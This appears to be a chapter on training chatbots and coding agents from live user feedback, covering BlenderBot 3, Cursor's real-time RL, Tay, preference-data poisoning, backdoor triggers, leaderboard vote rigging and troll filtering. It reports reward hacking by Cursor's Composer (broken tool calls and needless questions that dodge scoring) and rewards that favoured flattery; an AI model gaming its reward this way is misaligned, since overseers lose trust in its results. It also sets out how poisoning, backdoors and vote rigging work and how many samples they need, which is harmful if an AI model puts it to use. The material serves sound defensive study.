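KTO didn't exist when Meta retrained BlenderBot 3. For bad replies, Meta used a method from *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022), where Cringe stands for "contrastive iterative negative generation". Knowing that a word was wrong doesn't tell the chatbot which word would have been right, and the method addresses this basic problem with negative examples.

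An older method, unlikelihood training, simply pushes down the probability of each bad word, and the lost probability can go to something equally bad. The Cringe loss compares each word of a bad reply with an alternative drawn from the chatbot's own most likely choices at that point. If s₋ is the chatbot's raw score for the bad word and s₊ its score for the alternative, the loss is:

loss = log(1 + exp(s₋ − s₊))

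Suppose a bad reply names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and Canberra is among the chatbot's other likely choices. If the chatbot scores Sydney 5 and Canberra 4, the loss is about 1.3. Once training has reversed the scores, the loss is about 0.3. Good replies get the ordinary imitation loss, and a weight α sets how much the loss on bad replies counts.

The method relies on the chatbot's other likely words being better, and they may not be if the chatbot has no information about Australia. The method also penalises every word of a bad reply, including the harmless ones.

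After training, the chatbot writes new replies, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the process repeats with the larger dataset. Each round therefore works on the mistakes the chatbot still makes, which probably explains why the second round helped the small BlenderBot so much.

Xu and colleagues then ran three rounds on the full 175-billion-parameter model. The share of good replies rose from 85.3 percent to 88.7 percent after one round, 90.9 percent after two and 94.4 percent after three. The first and last versions started from the same pretrained model, so the gain came from the added training. These scores came from human raters, unlike those for the small model.

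When the team examined the chatbot's errors, they found that the reward model had failed to flag some poor replies, so for the second round they added simple rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation. They also used a label only when the reward model's confidence in it was above 80 percent. Someone who copies only the loss function, without these changes, may get less from each round.

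Live users liked the new version too, though there is less evidence. Over 957 conversations, they gave a thumbs-up to 3.47 percent of its messages and a thumbs-down to 1.40 percent, compared with 2.12 percent and 1.63 percent for the old version. They marked fewer messages as off topic or inappropriate but slightly more as nonsensical or repetitive, whereas crowdworkers found improvement in all four categories. With so few ratings, those differences may be due to chance.

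### Learning what unsafe conversations look like

The clearest benefit of the live data was a better safety classifier. An F1 score is high only if a classifier catches most unsafe messages and raises few false alarms. On conversations from the public demo, the original classifier had an F1 score of 51.4 out of 100. After training on labelled messages from the demo, it scored 98.4.

The first figure is unfairly low because the original classifier was running during the demo, so the chatbot's unsafe messages in the data were mostly ones it had already missed. But it scored between 80 and 94 on four older test sets, and nobody would have guessed from those scores how much it was missing with real users. The new classifier did about as well as the old one on three of those sets, but on the fourth, a collection of deliberate attacks by crowdworkers, it scored 78.7 compared with the old one's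 86.2. Developers should therefore keep testing on old attacks after adding new data.

A better classifier doesn't make the chatbot itself any safer. In the most hostile conversations, 64.2 percent of the original small model's replies were safe. Training on the reward model's good and bad labels improved its general quality but lowered this to 59.8 percent. Xu and colleagues suspected that the reward model measured too many things besides safety, and that some of the "good" examples were unsafe. They tried several remedies:

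| Added safety training | Quality score | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| Unsafe replies as examples to avoid | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| One fixed sentence that changes the subject | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| Varied sentences that name the sensitive subject | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| Varied sentences, plus examples of when not to use them | 90.4% | 99.6% |

Teaching the chatbot only what to avoid often made it incoherent. Teaching it a single safe sentence made it use that sentence everywhere, even in innocent conversations. The last method worked because it taught the chatbot both when to change the subject and when not to. The safety scores are probably somewhat too high, since the same classifier both picked out unsafe messages for training and graded the replies. The drop to 39.7 percent is still a useful warning to anyone who plans to train a chatbot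 on refusals alone.

### Finding the part that failed

A thumbs-down applies to a whole reply, even when only one step in producing it went wrong. Suppose someone asks who won last night's match, and the chatbot searches the internet for the wrong team. It may accurately summarise the page it finds and still give the wrong answer. A developer who penalises the reply in training discourages accurate summarising and does little to correct the search.

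In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to say whether the search query, the search results or the final reply was at fault. This "modular" feedback improved the chatbot more than feedback on the final reply alone. Written comments and good-or-bad ratings also helped, but less. Feedback on a 3-billion-parameter chatbot improved one with 175 billion parameters, so a developer can collect feedback with a smaller model that is cheaper to run and use it to improve a larger one.

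Most live users won't work out what went wrong with a search engine unless they're paid. A developer can get some of the same benefit by recording each step and having staff or a second model find the one that failed. Cursor did something similar with its model Composer 2.5, using written feedback on single turns to change the model's probabilities for those turns only.

### Cursor's real-time RL

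BlenderBot 3 went through one public cycle in ten months. Cursor's faster system began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion receives a reward of 0.75, a rejected one receives −0.25, and showing nothing receives 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25 percent.

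The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Users therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with a fifth fewer interruptions. This is an improvement, but a reward that counted only acceptances would have been about the same for both models.

In March 2026 Cursor described how it had extended the method, which it calls "real-time RL", to Composer, an agent that can read files, run commands and edit code. It used the five-hour cycle described earlier. In an A/B test, which randomly assigned users to different versions, Jackson and colleagues found that Composer's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code. Users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3 percent.

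The gains are modest and reported without margins of error. They are more convincing than a rise in the training reward would be, because the test compared versions among real users. But people can keep an edit without checking it, so the first figure doesn't prove that the code was better.

Real-time RL is also one part of a larger training programme, and it uses users' reactions to refine a model that has already learned to program from other training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, and Composer 2.5 used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

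### Two faults in production

Composer acts by calling tools, such as one that opens a file, and sometimes it produces a call that the software can't run. Cursor originally discarded these examples, which seems sensible, since a broken call is little evidence of the quality of the code. But training made failed attempts at hard tasks less likely, while broken calls on the same tasks went unpenalized. Over many updates, Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as bad examples.

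The other fault came from a reward that depended partly on Composer's edits. A bad edit could lower the reward, but asking the user a question carried no such risk, so Composer learned to ask questions when an edit was risky. Some of those questions usefully clarified vague requests. However, the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and write the code. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

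Both faults let Composer avoid being judged. Tab can also do this by showing nothing, which earns zero, but its designers chose that value deliberately and worked out when the model should show nothing. Before training, a developer can list every way an interaction can end without a score, including errors, timeouts, questions and refusals, and consider what would happen if the model used each one more often.

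RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within ten seconds. This gives a reward without a reward model. It also penalises suggestions that take longer than ten seconds to read, so it could train a model to make shorter suggestions.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

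Jackson and colleagues accept that production offers more opportunities for reward hacking, because a model can learn to exploit every stage of the data pipeline. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users react badly when their work doesn't get done, so each hack amounts to a bug report. They add that if the reward "truly captures what users want", a higher reward means a better model by definition.

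Reward hacking happens only where the reward fails to capture what users want, and users' reactions don't always reveal that failure. Programmers will often notice code that doesn't run, and they will undo it or complain. They are less likely to notice a security flaw in code that works. If they keep the edit and don't complain, the reward counts it as a success.

In Cursor's own examples, users deserve only part of the credit for exposing faults. Engineers found the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, which they can also do in simulations. While training Composer 2, Cursor noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal, and added rewards to discourage such habits. Production data helps engineers find faults that a simulation doesn't contain, but someone still has to look for them.

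The argument is weaker for a conversational chatbot, whose users may enjoy the fault. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeated improvements to chat models in production, reports on models that predicted whether a user would continue or press thumbs-up. In a small study, their scores generally agreed with those of an ordinary reward model. The developers nevertheless found them unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

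- Users rarely rated a clarifying question but did rate the final answer, so the thumbs model favoured long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-ups tended to come at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, so the model learned to reward flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings differed between activities such as romantic role-play and making images. The model could score well by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
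- A user's mood in earlier turns influenced the prediction more than it should have, at the expense of the latest reply.

After an experiment with direct training failed, the developers used these predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies, from which they chose training examples. This is safer because ranking can pick only from replies the chatbot already produces, while reinforcement learning keeps pushing it towards whatever scores higher. Ranking still carries some risk, because training on the chosen replies moves the chatbot towards them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes more direct training on users' "love" reactions, which a later section examines.

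Cursor and the chat developers both learned from live users, but their models made opposite errors. Cursor's Composer asked needless questions because its reward had no penalty for asking. The chat developers' model gave long answers instead of asking, because the thumbs model had little praise for questions in its training data. In both cases, missing feedback, rather than anything users had said, shaped what the model learned.

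### How often to train

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a deployed system should keep learning as long as it receives a reward signal and the world is too complicated for it to master. Programming libraries change, users' goals shift, and situations arise that no training set included. The system's own actions also change the conditions it works in. On this view, keeping a model fixed until the next big retraining wastes information that it receives every day.

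Their examples are Tab and the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2021, Lyft began updating its method of matching drivers with passengers while the system was running. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Lyft's engineers admitted that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can update itself, and they ran extensive experiments before using it everywhere.

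The case for frequent updating is strong for Lyft because a completed ride is close to what both the company and the passenger want. A thumbs-up is a much poorer measure of good advice, and updating faster doesn't improve it. For chatbots, a system's effect on its own conditions can also be a reason against frequent updating. Behdin and colleagues mention recommendation systems that alter what users prefer. If a chatbot does the same, its later ratings come from people it has already influenced, and frequent training on those ratings could reinforce the change.

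The right cycle length also depends on how long users need to judge the result. Users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, so a five-hour cycle is long enough to include their reactions. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work unattended for hours, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would be judging finished work. A five-hour cycle is too short to capture how users judge personal advice that they come to regret only later.

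## How hostile users corrupt the training data

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a nineteen-year-old American woman on Twitter and replied to anyone who wrote to it. Microsoft promoted it with the line "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in Fortune, 2016). Some users began sending it racist and sexist messages, and it soon posted similar ones. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

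In its first statement, Microsoft treated the trouble as a side effect of learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Two days after launching Tay, it apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a specific vulnerability, but The Next Web (2016) noted that it did not explain what the vulnerability was. Microsoft had built filters and tested Tay with small groups of users, but neither this work nor its experience with Xiaoice, a similar chatbot in China, prepared it for users who were trying to break the system. Xiaoice had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident.

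We still don't know how much Tay learned. It would repeat a sentence if a user told it to, and many of its worst tweets were made this way. A chatbot that repeats a sentence on command hasn't necessarily learned anything, and its developer can fix the fault by removing the feature. But Zeus News also gave an example that no one had dictated. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay may have drawn on text Microsoft used before the launch, stored conversations, or something it learned that day, and we can't tell which from the tweets alone. The case is good evidence that strangers will organise to corrupt a public chatbot within hours, but we can't learn much from it about how their messages affect a model's weights.

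### What an attacker controls

| What the attacker controls | Who has this access | What the attacker can add to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | Annotators who judge other people's conversations | False verdicts on replies that are already there |
| Prompts and ratings | Anyone with an account on a chatbot that trains on its users' ratings | False verdicts on replies that the attacker steered the chatbot into giving |
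| Training text | Anyone whose own words the model learns to imitate, such as the players of LIGHT | Whatever the attacker likes |

An attacker can do little with ratings alone. If a chatbot never claims that a certain bank has failed, nobody can give that claim a thumbs-up. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why developers have widely seen user feedback as low-risk: honest ratings would drown out a few false ones, preference tuning seemed to change a model's tone and style but not its factual knowledge, and users could not write the replies they were rating.

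The last reason is weaker than it looks, because the person who rates a reply usually also wrote the message that prompted it. Few members of the public can submit ratings but not messages.

Early research on poisoning language models assumed that attackers had more access than this. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, summarise two studies from 2023. Alexander Wan and colleagues found that as few as 100 poisoned examples of instruction-following could make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr poisoned the human preferences used to train a reward model, to try to create a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a message contains a particular trigger. Their trigger made the chatbot comply with harmful requests. Both attacks required tampering with the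 training examples, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do directly.

### Poisoning with an ordinary account

Hillel and colleagues first tested whether preference tuning can teach a model a falsehood. They put false statements directly into 200 of the 2,000 training examples, as someone with access to the developer's files could. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on this data using KTO, the method for single ratings described earlier. The model chose the false statement in 97 percent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 percent of open-ended answers. Its score on a test of general ability barely changed, from 63.2 to 62.9 percent, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the problem.

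They then limited the attacker to sending messages and rating the replies. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same message can produce different replies. The attacker sends a message that sometimes gets the chatbot to make a false statement, and gives the reply a high rating when it does. This looks like ordinary feedback in the developer's records because the chatbot did write the reply.

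The attack works because preference tuning makes rewarded replies more likely, however the user obtained them. The chatbot must already produce the falsehood sometimes, so that the attacker has something to reward, but not always, or there would be little left to strengthen. Training changes the model for everyone, so a falsehood that becomes more likely in the attacker's contrived exchange can also become more likely when someone else asks a plain question about the same subject.

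When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model chose false statements about an invented animal in 51 to 65 percent of multiple-choice questions, up from 5 percent. The exact figure depended on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34 to 80.7 percent. The model also wrote insecure code in 60 percent of its open-ended answers to programming tasks. The code didn't check that a server was genuine, which can let an attacker intercept data. It would still run normally, so few users would have a reason to complain.

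### The limits of the attack

The multiple-choice results are less alarming than they look. Each question about the invented animal had two possible answers, so guessing would have produced the false one 50 percent of the time. The rise from 5 to 51 percent shows that the attack removed the model's tendency to choose the true answer, but not that it taught the model the false claim. The 65 percent result is better evidence that it did.

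The attack was much weaker at spreading false facts when the model was asked open questions, the kind people usually ask chatbots. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10 to 40 percent of them poisoned, and the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers only 16 percent of the time.

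Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code was easier to teach than the invented animal because the model could already write it. The attack only had to make one familiar way of writing code more likely than another, whereas the invented animal contradicted what the model would otherwise have said. If that is right, developers should worry more about users encouraging bad habits the model already has than about users inventing facts.

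The attack was also weak under DPO, which trains on pairs of replies. The model chose the false statement in 11 percent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5 percent of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues describe these effects as comparable to KTO's, but the percentages are far lower.

DPO is still not a safeguard, because attackers who can write the pairs themselves do better. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tried to make models that handle images as well as text give misleading answers about which foods are healthy. With 2 percent of the pairs poisoned, it reports success rates of 97 and 87 percent on two models and 48.5 percent on a third. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10 percent of the pairs to make models express hostility to AI. The models learned to prefer the attacker's reply in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only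 partly to their answers to new prompts.

Hillel and colleagues simulated the users and trained only small models whose weights are public. They checked whether GPT-5, a much stronger model, would produce the false replies that the attack requires, and it did so 43 percent of the time. But they could not train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings or test the safeguards of a commercial system. They also trained directly on the ratings, whereas many developers train a reward model first, which might weaken the attack or spread its effects to similar replies.

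### Why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share

Hillel and colleagues found that adding honest feedback diluted the effect of poisoned examples much less than one might expect. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news in 73 percent of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34 percent with no poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

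They also fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, which depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

Suppose an attack needs 200 poisoned ratings when there are 1,800 honest ones. The table shows how many poisoned ratings the attacker would need with 18,000 honest ratings, and with 180,000.

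| Honest ratings | Share that 200 poisoned ratings make up | Poisoned ratings needed if the share matters | Poisoned ratings needed if the number matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 10% | 200 | 200 |
| 18,000 | 1.1% | 2,000 | 200 |
| 180,000 | 0.11% | 20,000 | 200 |

Twenty people who each rate one reply a day can supply 200 ratings in ten days. To supply 20,000 in the same time, an attacker would need 2,000 people or many fake accounts. BlenderBot 3's users gave about 107,000 ratings in the conversations that Meta analysed, so 200 ratings would have been less than 0.2 percent of the total.

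The number of poisoned examples can matter because the model processes examples in small batches and its weights change after each batch. Adding honest data mostly adds more batches, so each poisoned example still changes the weights. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the honest examples mostly don't undo this change, because the poisoned examples all push the model towards the same reply while the honest ones are largely about other things.

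A simple formula shows when this holds. Let P be the number of poisoned ratings and H the number of honest ones. If each poisoned rating pushes the model towards the false reply by an amount a, and each honest rating pushes it away by an average of b, then:

total push towards the false reply ≈ aP − bH

If nobody else asks about the subject, b is zero and honest ratings give no protection, however many there are. If a is 1 and b is 0.01, 200 poisoned ratings produce a total push of 182 against 1,800 honest ratings and 20 against 18,000. Against 180,000, the push is negative and the attack fails. Real training isn't this tidy, but the formula explains why dilution protects popular subjects better than obscure ones. Many people will correct a chatbot about the capital of France, but hardly anyone will correct it about a village doctor or a small firm's product.

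The share of poisoned ratings does matter if the developer trains on a random sample of fixed size. A sample of 2,000 drawn from 18,000 honest and 200 poisoned ratings would contain only about 22 poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues' experiments also don't show that a fixed number of poisoned examples works for every attack. They studied simple backdoors inserted by an attacker who wrote the training text, and did not test whether the backdoors would survive the full training of a commercial chatbot.

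### Poison spread over several stages of training

Later training on clean data can weaken the effect of poisoned data, but studies disagree about how much. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the reasoning examples used to train a small model, then trained the model with DPO on 10,000 clean examples of mathematical reasoning. The attack weakened but still succeeded more than half the time.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how people who have never used a chatbot could poison its training data by posting comments on public websites. They estimated that, after the usual filters, comments could poison about 0.13 percent of the pages in a typical collection of web text. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would therefore have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible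 with automated posting. When they trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, fine-tuning on clean data removed much of the effect. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent.

An attack that looks harmless after one training stage can still help a later attack. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned about 90 of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, or 2 percent. A trigger phrase then got harmful answers more than 90 percent of the time. Preference tuning on clean data reduced that rate to nearly zero, which would suggest to most developers that the backdoor was gone.

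However, the backdoor came back easily when the preference data was poisoned too. With 0.5 percent of the refusal examples (about 22) and at most 1 percent of the DPO pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded almost every time. When only the DPO pairs were poisoned, the attack needed 2 percent of them to succeed every time. The difference between poisoning one dataset and poisoning both was greater with reinforcement learning. Poisoning 5 percent of the reward model's training data had little effect by itself, and a backdoor from poisoned refusal examples did not last through clean training, but poisoning both brought the backdoor back.

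Sanderson and colleagues gave their attackers direct control over training examples, so people with ordinary accounts may not be able to do the same. But if a developer uses conversations from a public demo both as examples for the model to imitate and as a source of ratings, one group of trolls can influence both stages of training. Testing each dataset separately could then miss an attack that works only when the two are combined.

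### Rigging votes on comparison sites

On a comparison site such as Arena, an attacker may want to change a model's public ranking rather than its behaviour. The wording of a reply often reveals which unnamed model wrote it. Huang, Nasr and colleagues, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), trained simple classifiers on the words in each model's replies. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers could identify a target model with more than 95 percent accuracy. The attacker can then vote for that model whenever it appears.

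In one simulation, an attacker needed 696 votes to move a model from second place to first, and 3,127 to move another from fifth to first. The attacker had to keep asking questions until the right model came up, so the move from fifth to first took about 206,000 questions, or 66 for every vote.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can waste fewer questions by also voting on matchups that don't include the target model. Arena gives each model a score s, chosen so that the chance of model A beating model B is σ(s_A − s_B), where σ is the logistic function used earlier for reward models. Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also move the target up or down. With this method, Min and colleagues could improve a model's rank by adding only hundreds of new votes to 1.7 million real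 ones.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, is more reassuring about large sites. It found that in a dataset of about 100,000 real votes, fewer than 2,000 rigged votes could move many models up two or three places. But the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. At that rate, a similar rise in Arena's main text ranking, which has more than five million votes, would take up to about 100,000 rigged votes.

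The estimates differ partly because the number of rigged votes needed to raise a model's rank depends on how close its score is to those of the models above it. Some models are almost tied, and *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003 percent of the votes can change the order at the top. A small number of rigged votes can therefore change which model comes first while barely changing the scores.

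Honest votes dilute rigged votes better than honest ratings dilute poisoned training data, because every honest vote on a model helps determine its score. Suppose a model has won half of its 10,000 comparisons. A hundred false wins would raise its win rate to about 50.5 percent. If it had won half of 100,000, the same hundred would raise it to only 50.05 percent, so b in the formula above is well above zero.

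An attacker can also change a ranking without casting a false vote. Fleisig and colleagues found that some models do much better in certain languages, and they moved one model from 33rd place to 18th by adding real votes from conversations in Hungarian. The same could happen in a demo if an organised group asked about only one subject and rated every reply honestly. The developer would then misjudge what most users want, even though the ratings were accurate.

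Rigged votes could get into training through the data Arena shares with developers. If a developer trains on the votes as pairs of preferred and rejected replies, a vote cast to raise a model's rank also becomes a poisoned training example.

### Known attacks

None of these studies reports a successful poisoning of a commercial chatbot through its users' ratings. Hillel and colleagues simulated their attack, and the vote-rigging studies worked offline with old votes. Arena told Huang and colleagues in January 2025 that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. Tay is the closest public case, but its attackers used messages rather than ratings, and the effect on its training is unknown.

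The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened. The result of a successful attack could look like an ordinary mistake, such as an insecure line of code or a false statement about a small company. To recognise it as an attack, the developer would have to trace the mistake to particular ratings. The public would hear of it only if the developer chose to publish the finding.

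## Filtering out hostile users without losing honest ones

A developer who expects some users to lie can judge each rating separately or use a user's whole record to decide whether to trust them. One odd rating is weak evidence of bad faith, because honest people make mistakes and disagree. A long record of odd ratings is stronger evidence, but discarding the whole record also loses the user's accurate ratings.

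*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) is the founding study on choosing which users to learn from. Ju, Xu and colleagues tried to find "the helpers" and ignore "the trolls". Their users labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and the researchers trained a safety classifier on the labels.

### From single labels to whole records

A model trained on a false label may simply learn it, so that model is a poor judge of whether the label is true. The researchers therefore divided the data into three parts, trained a model on two of them and used it to check the labels in the third. They did this three times, so that every label was compared with the prediction of a model that had never seen it. They could then use the disagreements in several ways:

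- Per-example removal discards every label that the model disagrees with, whoever gave it.
- Per-user removal counts each user's disagreements and discards everything from users who have too many.
- The combined method discards those users, then also discards individual labels from the remaining users if the model disagrees with them.
- A soft score mixes the evidence about one label with the evidence about the person who gave it.

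For the soft score, let t(i) be the trustworthiness of example i, meaning how likely the model thinks the user's label is. The score is:

score(i) = α × t(i) + (1 − α) × (average t of the same user's other examples)

When α is 1, the score depends only on the example itself, and when α is 0, it depends only on the user's other examples. Suppose α is 0.4 and the developer keeps examples that score above 0.5. If an honest user whose other labels average 0.9 gives one surprising label with a t of 0.3, it scores 0.66 and the developer keeps it. If a troll whose other labels average 0.2 gives one plausible label with a t of 0.7, it scores 0.40 and the developer discards it.

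The researchers also cleaned the validation data, the examples engineers use to decide when to stop training. If trolls have corrupted those examples, engineers may pick the version of the model that best fits the trolls' data.

### The SafetyMix results

To test the methods, Ju and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix from 30,000 messages, of which a tenth were unsafe. Crowdworkers had written half of the messages normally and half with the aim of fooling a classifier. The researchers assigned them to simulated users of several kinds:

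| Simulated user | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | Correct |
| Troll | Ordinary | Some share reversed |
| Master troll | Written to fool a classifier | Some share reversed |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | Some share random |
| Safe troll | Both kinds | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Both kinds | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Written to fool a classifier, and all unsafe | Always "safe" |

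When half the users were trolls, a classifier trained on all the labels had an error rate of 31 percent. Per-example removal reduced this to 19 percent and the combined method to 12 percent. A classifier trained only on honest users' labels had an error rate of 4 percent, so the combined method eliminated about 70 percent of the error the trolls added. Across the benchmark, methods that used users' records generally did best.

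The removal methods made the classifier worse when gaslight trolls submitted only disguised unsafe messages and marked them all safe. Its error rate was 28 to 38 percent with these methods, compared with 21 percent with no filter.

The likely reason is that the filter learns what is normal from the same data it is meant to clean. Suppose honest users and gaslight trolls submit 500 messages per group in total, and a tenth of the honest users' messages are unsafe. The data then contains 50 unsafe messages with the right label and 500 with the wrong one. A model trained on this mixture learns to classify disguised abuse as safe. Its predictions then conflict with the labels of honest users who marked such messages unsafe, so the filter removes those labels.

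These experiments were small, and the classifier was a 12-layer network first trained on Reddit, far weaker than current language models. A current model would recognise much disguised abuse without learning from users, which might prevent this failure. It would help less with a claim about an obscure company, where users' ratings may be the developer's only evidence.

The researchers also tested the methods on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, and methods that looked at users' records again did best. This test covered only 527 messages from 81 conversations, and it measured how well the methods detected trolls, without retraining a model on the remaining messages. Meta later retrained a model for BlenderBot 3x, and a similar filter on users produced the small gain in accuracy described earlier.

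### Finding careless users with two models

Later research has mostly studied careless raters, who are easier to model than hostile ones. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposed showing users two replies to the same message, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker one. People who read both will usually choose the stronger model's reply, while people who click at random will choose it half the time.

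Let μ be the chance that an attentive user prefers the stronger model's reply, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. Then:

chance of choosing the stronger model = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50 comparisons, and a user with an η of 0.2 picks it about 27 times. After ten comparisons, the expected difference is about two choices, which is too small to tell the two users apart.

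Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each compared 50 pairs of replies, discarded the least attentive fifth of users and trained a model on the rest of the data using DPO. In four main tests, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points. It did not help when both replies in a pair came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then looked the same.

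This is a clever substitute for the test questions that companies slip into paid annotators' work. Cai and Li think those questions are unsuitable for live users because a chatbot company doesn't choose what people ask. But the method assumes that bad raters are inattentive. A troll who votes dishonestly on only one chosen subject would seem attentive, while a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter replies would seem careless.

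### What a removal rule does to dissenters

A worked example shows how often a filter makes that second mistake. Suppose a developer has ten ratings from each user and removes anyone who disagrees with the model's predictions five or more times. An ordinary honest user disagrees 15 percent of the time. A troll reverses 80 percent of their ratings, so they disagree 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71 percent of the time. An honest user with unusual views disagrees 35 percent of the time.

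If the disagreements are independent, the binomial distribution gives each user's chance of removal. The table also shows what happens with fewer or more ratings:

| Ratings per user | Disagreements that lead to removal | Ordinary honest user removed | Honest dissenter removed | Troll removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 or more | 6% | 28% | 80% |
| 10 | 5 or more | 1% | 25% | 96% |
| 20 | 10 or more | Under 0.1% | 12% | 99% |

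With ten ratings, the rule removes about a quarter of dissenters, but a test that included only trolls and typical users would still show excellent results. Suppose there are 850 ordinary users, 100 dissenters and 50 trolls. The rule removes about 48 trolls, 25 dissenters and 8 ordinary users, so about 40 percent of the people it removes are honest. Dissenters fall from 10.5 percent of honest users to about 8 percent. The next model learns from that narrower group, which may make dissenters' ratings look even more unusual in the next round.

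More ratings per user would help, but most live users, like BlenderBot 3's, give very few.

Per-example removal is no better for dissenters. It would keep all 100 in the data but discard the 35 percent of their ratings that differ from the model's predictions, and those ratings are what make their views distinctive.

The rule is less likely to remove a careful attacker than a dissenter. If an account gives nine honest ratings and one poisoned one, the rule removes it only about 3 percent of the time, even if the poisoned rating always differs from the model's. An attacker with 200 such accounts would lose about seven and get about 193 poisoned ratings into the training data. That number matters because Hillel and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning depends mainly on how many ratings are poisoned.

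### Real spammers and real disagreement

There is evidence that real filters make these mistakes. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, looked for datasets that still contained answers from known spammers, meaning annotators whose work had failed quality checks, and found two suitable ones among 22 candidates. In one, 123 people had judged the same 350 items for harmful language, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers had answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 were spammers.

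The researchers tested three common filters that score people by how they label. On the survey of crowdworkers, no filter classified people more accurately than treating everyone as honest. On the harmful-language data, two of the filters helped a little and worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 percent of people. Beyond about 5 percent, removing more people moved the average answers further from those of the honest annotators.

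The filters failed because they used disagreement with others to identify spammers. Most of the spammers answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who answers "no" to everything agrees with the majority whenever the majority says no. Thumbs ratings have the same weakness. If 85 percent of a chatbot's replies are good, a user who always presses thumbs-up disagrees with an accurate reward model 15 percent of the time, the same rate as the ordinary honest user in the table.

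These spammers were paid workers who probably wanted to finish quickly, so the exact percentages may not apply to trolls. A developer should still treat 5 percent as a warning level and read a sample of the discarded conversations before removing more.

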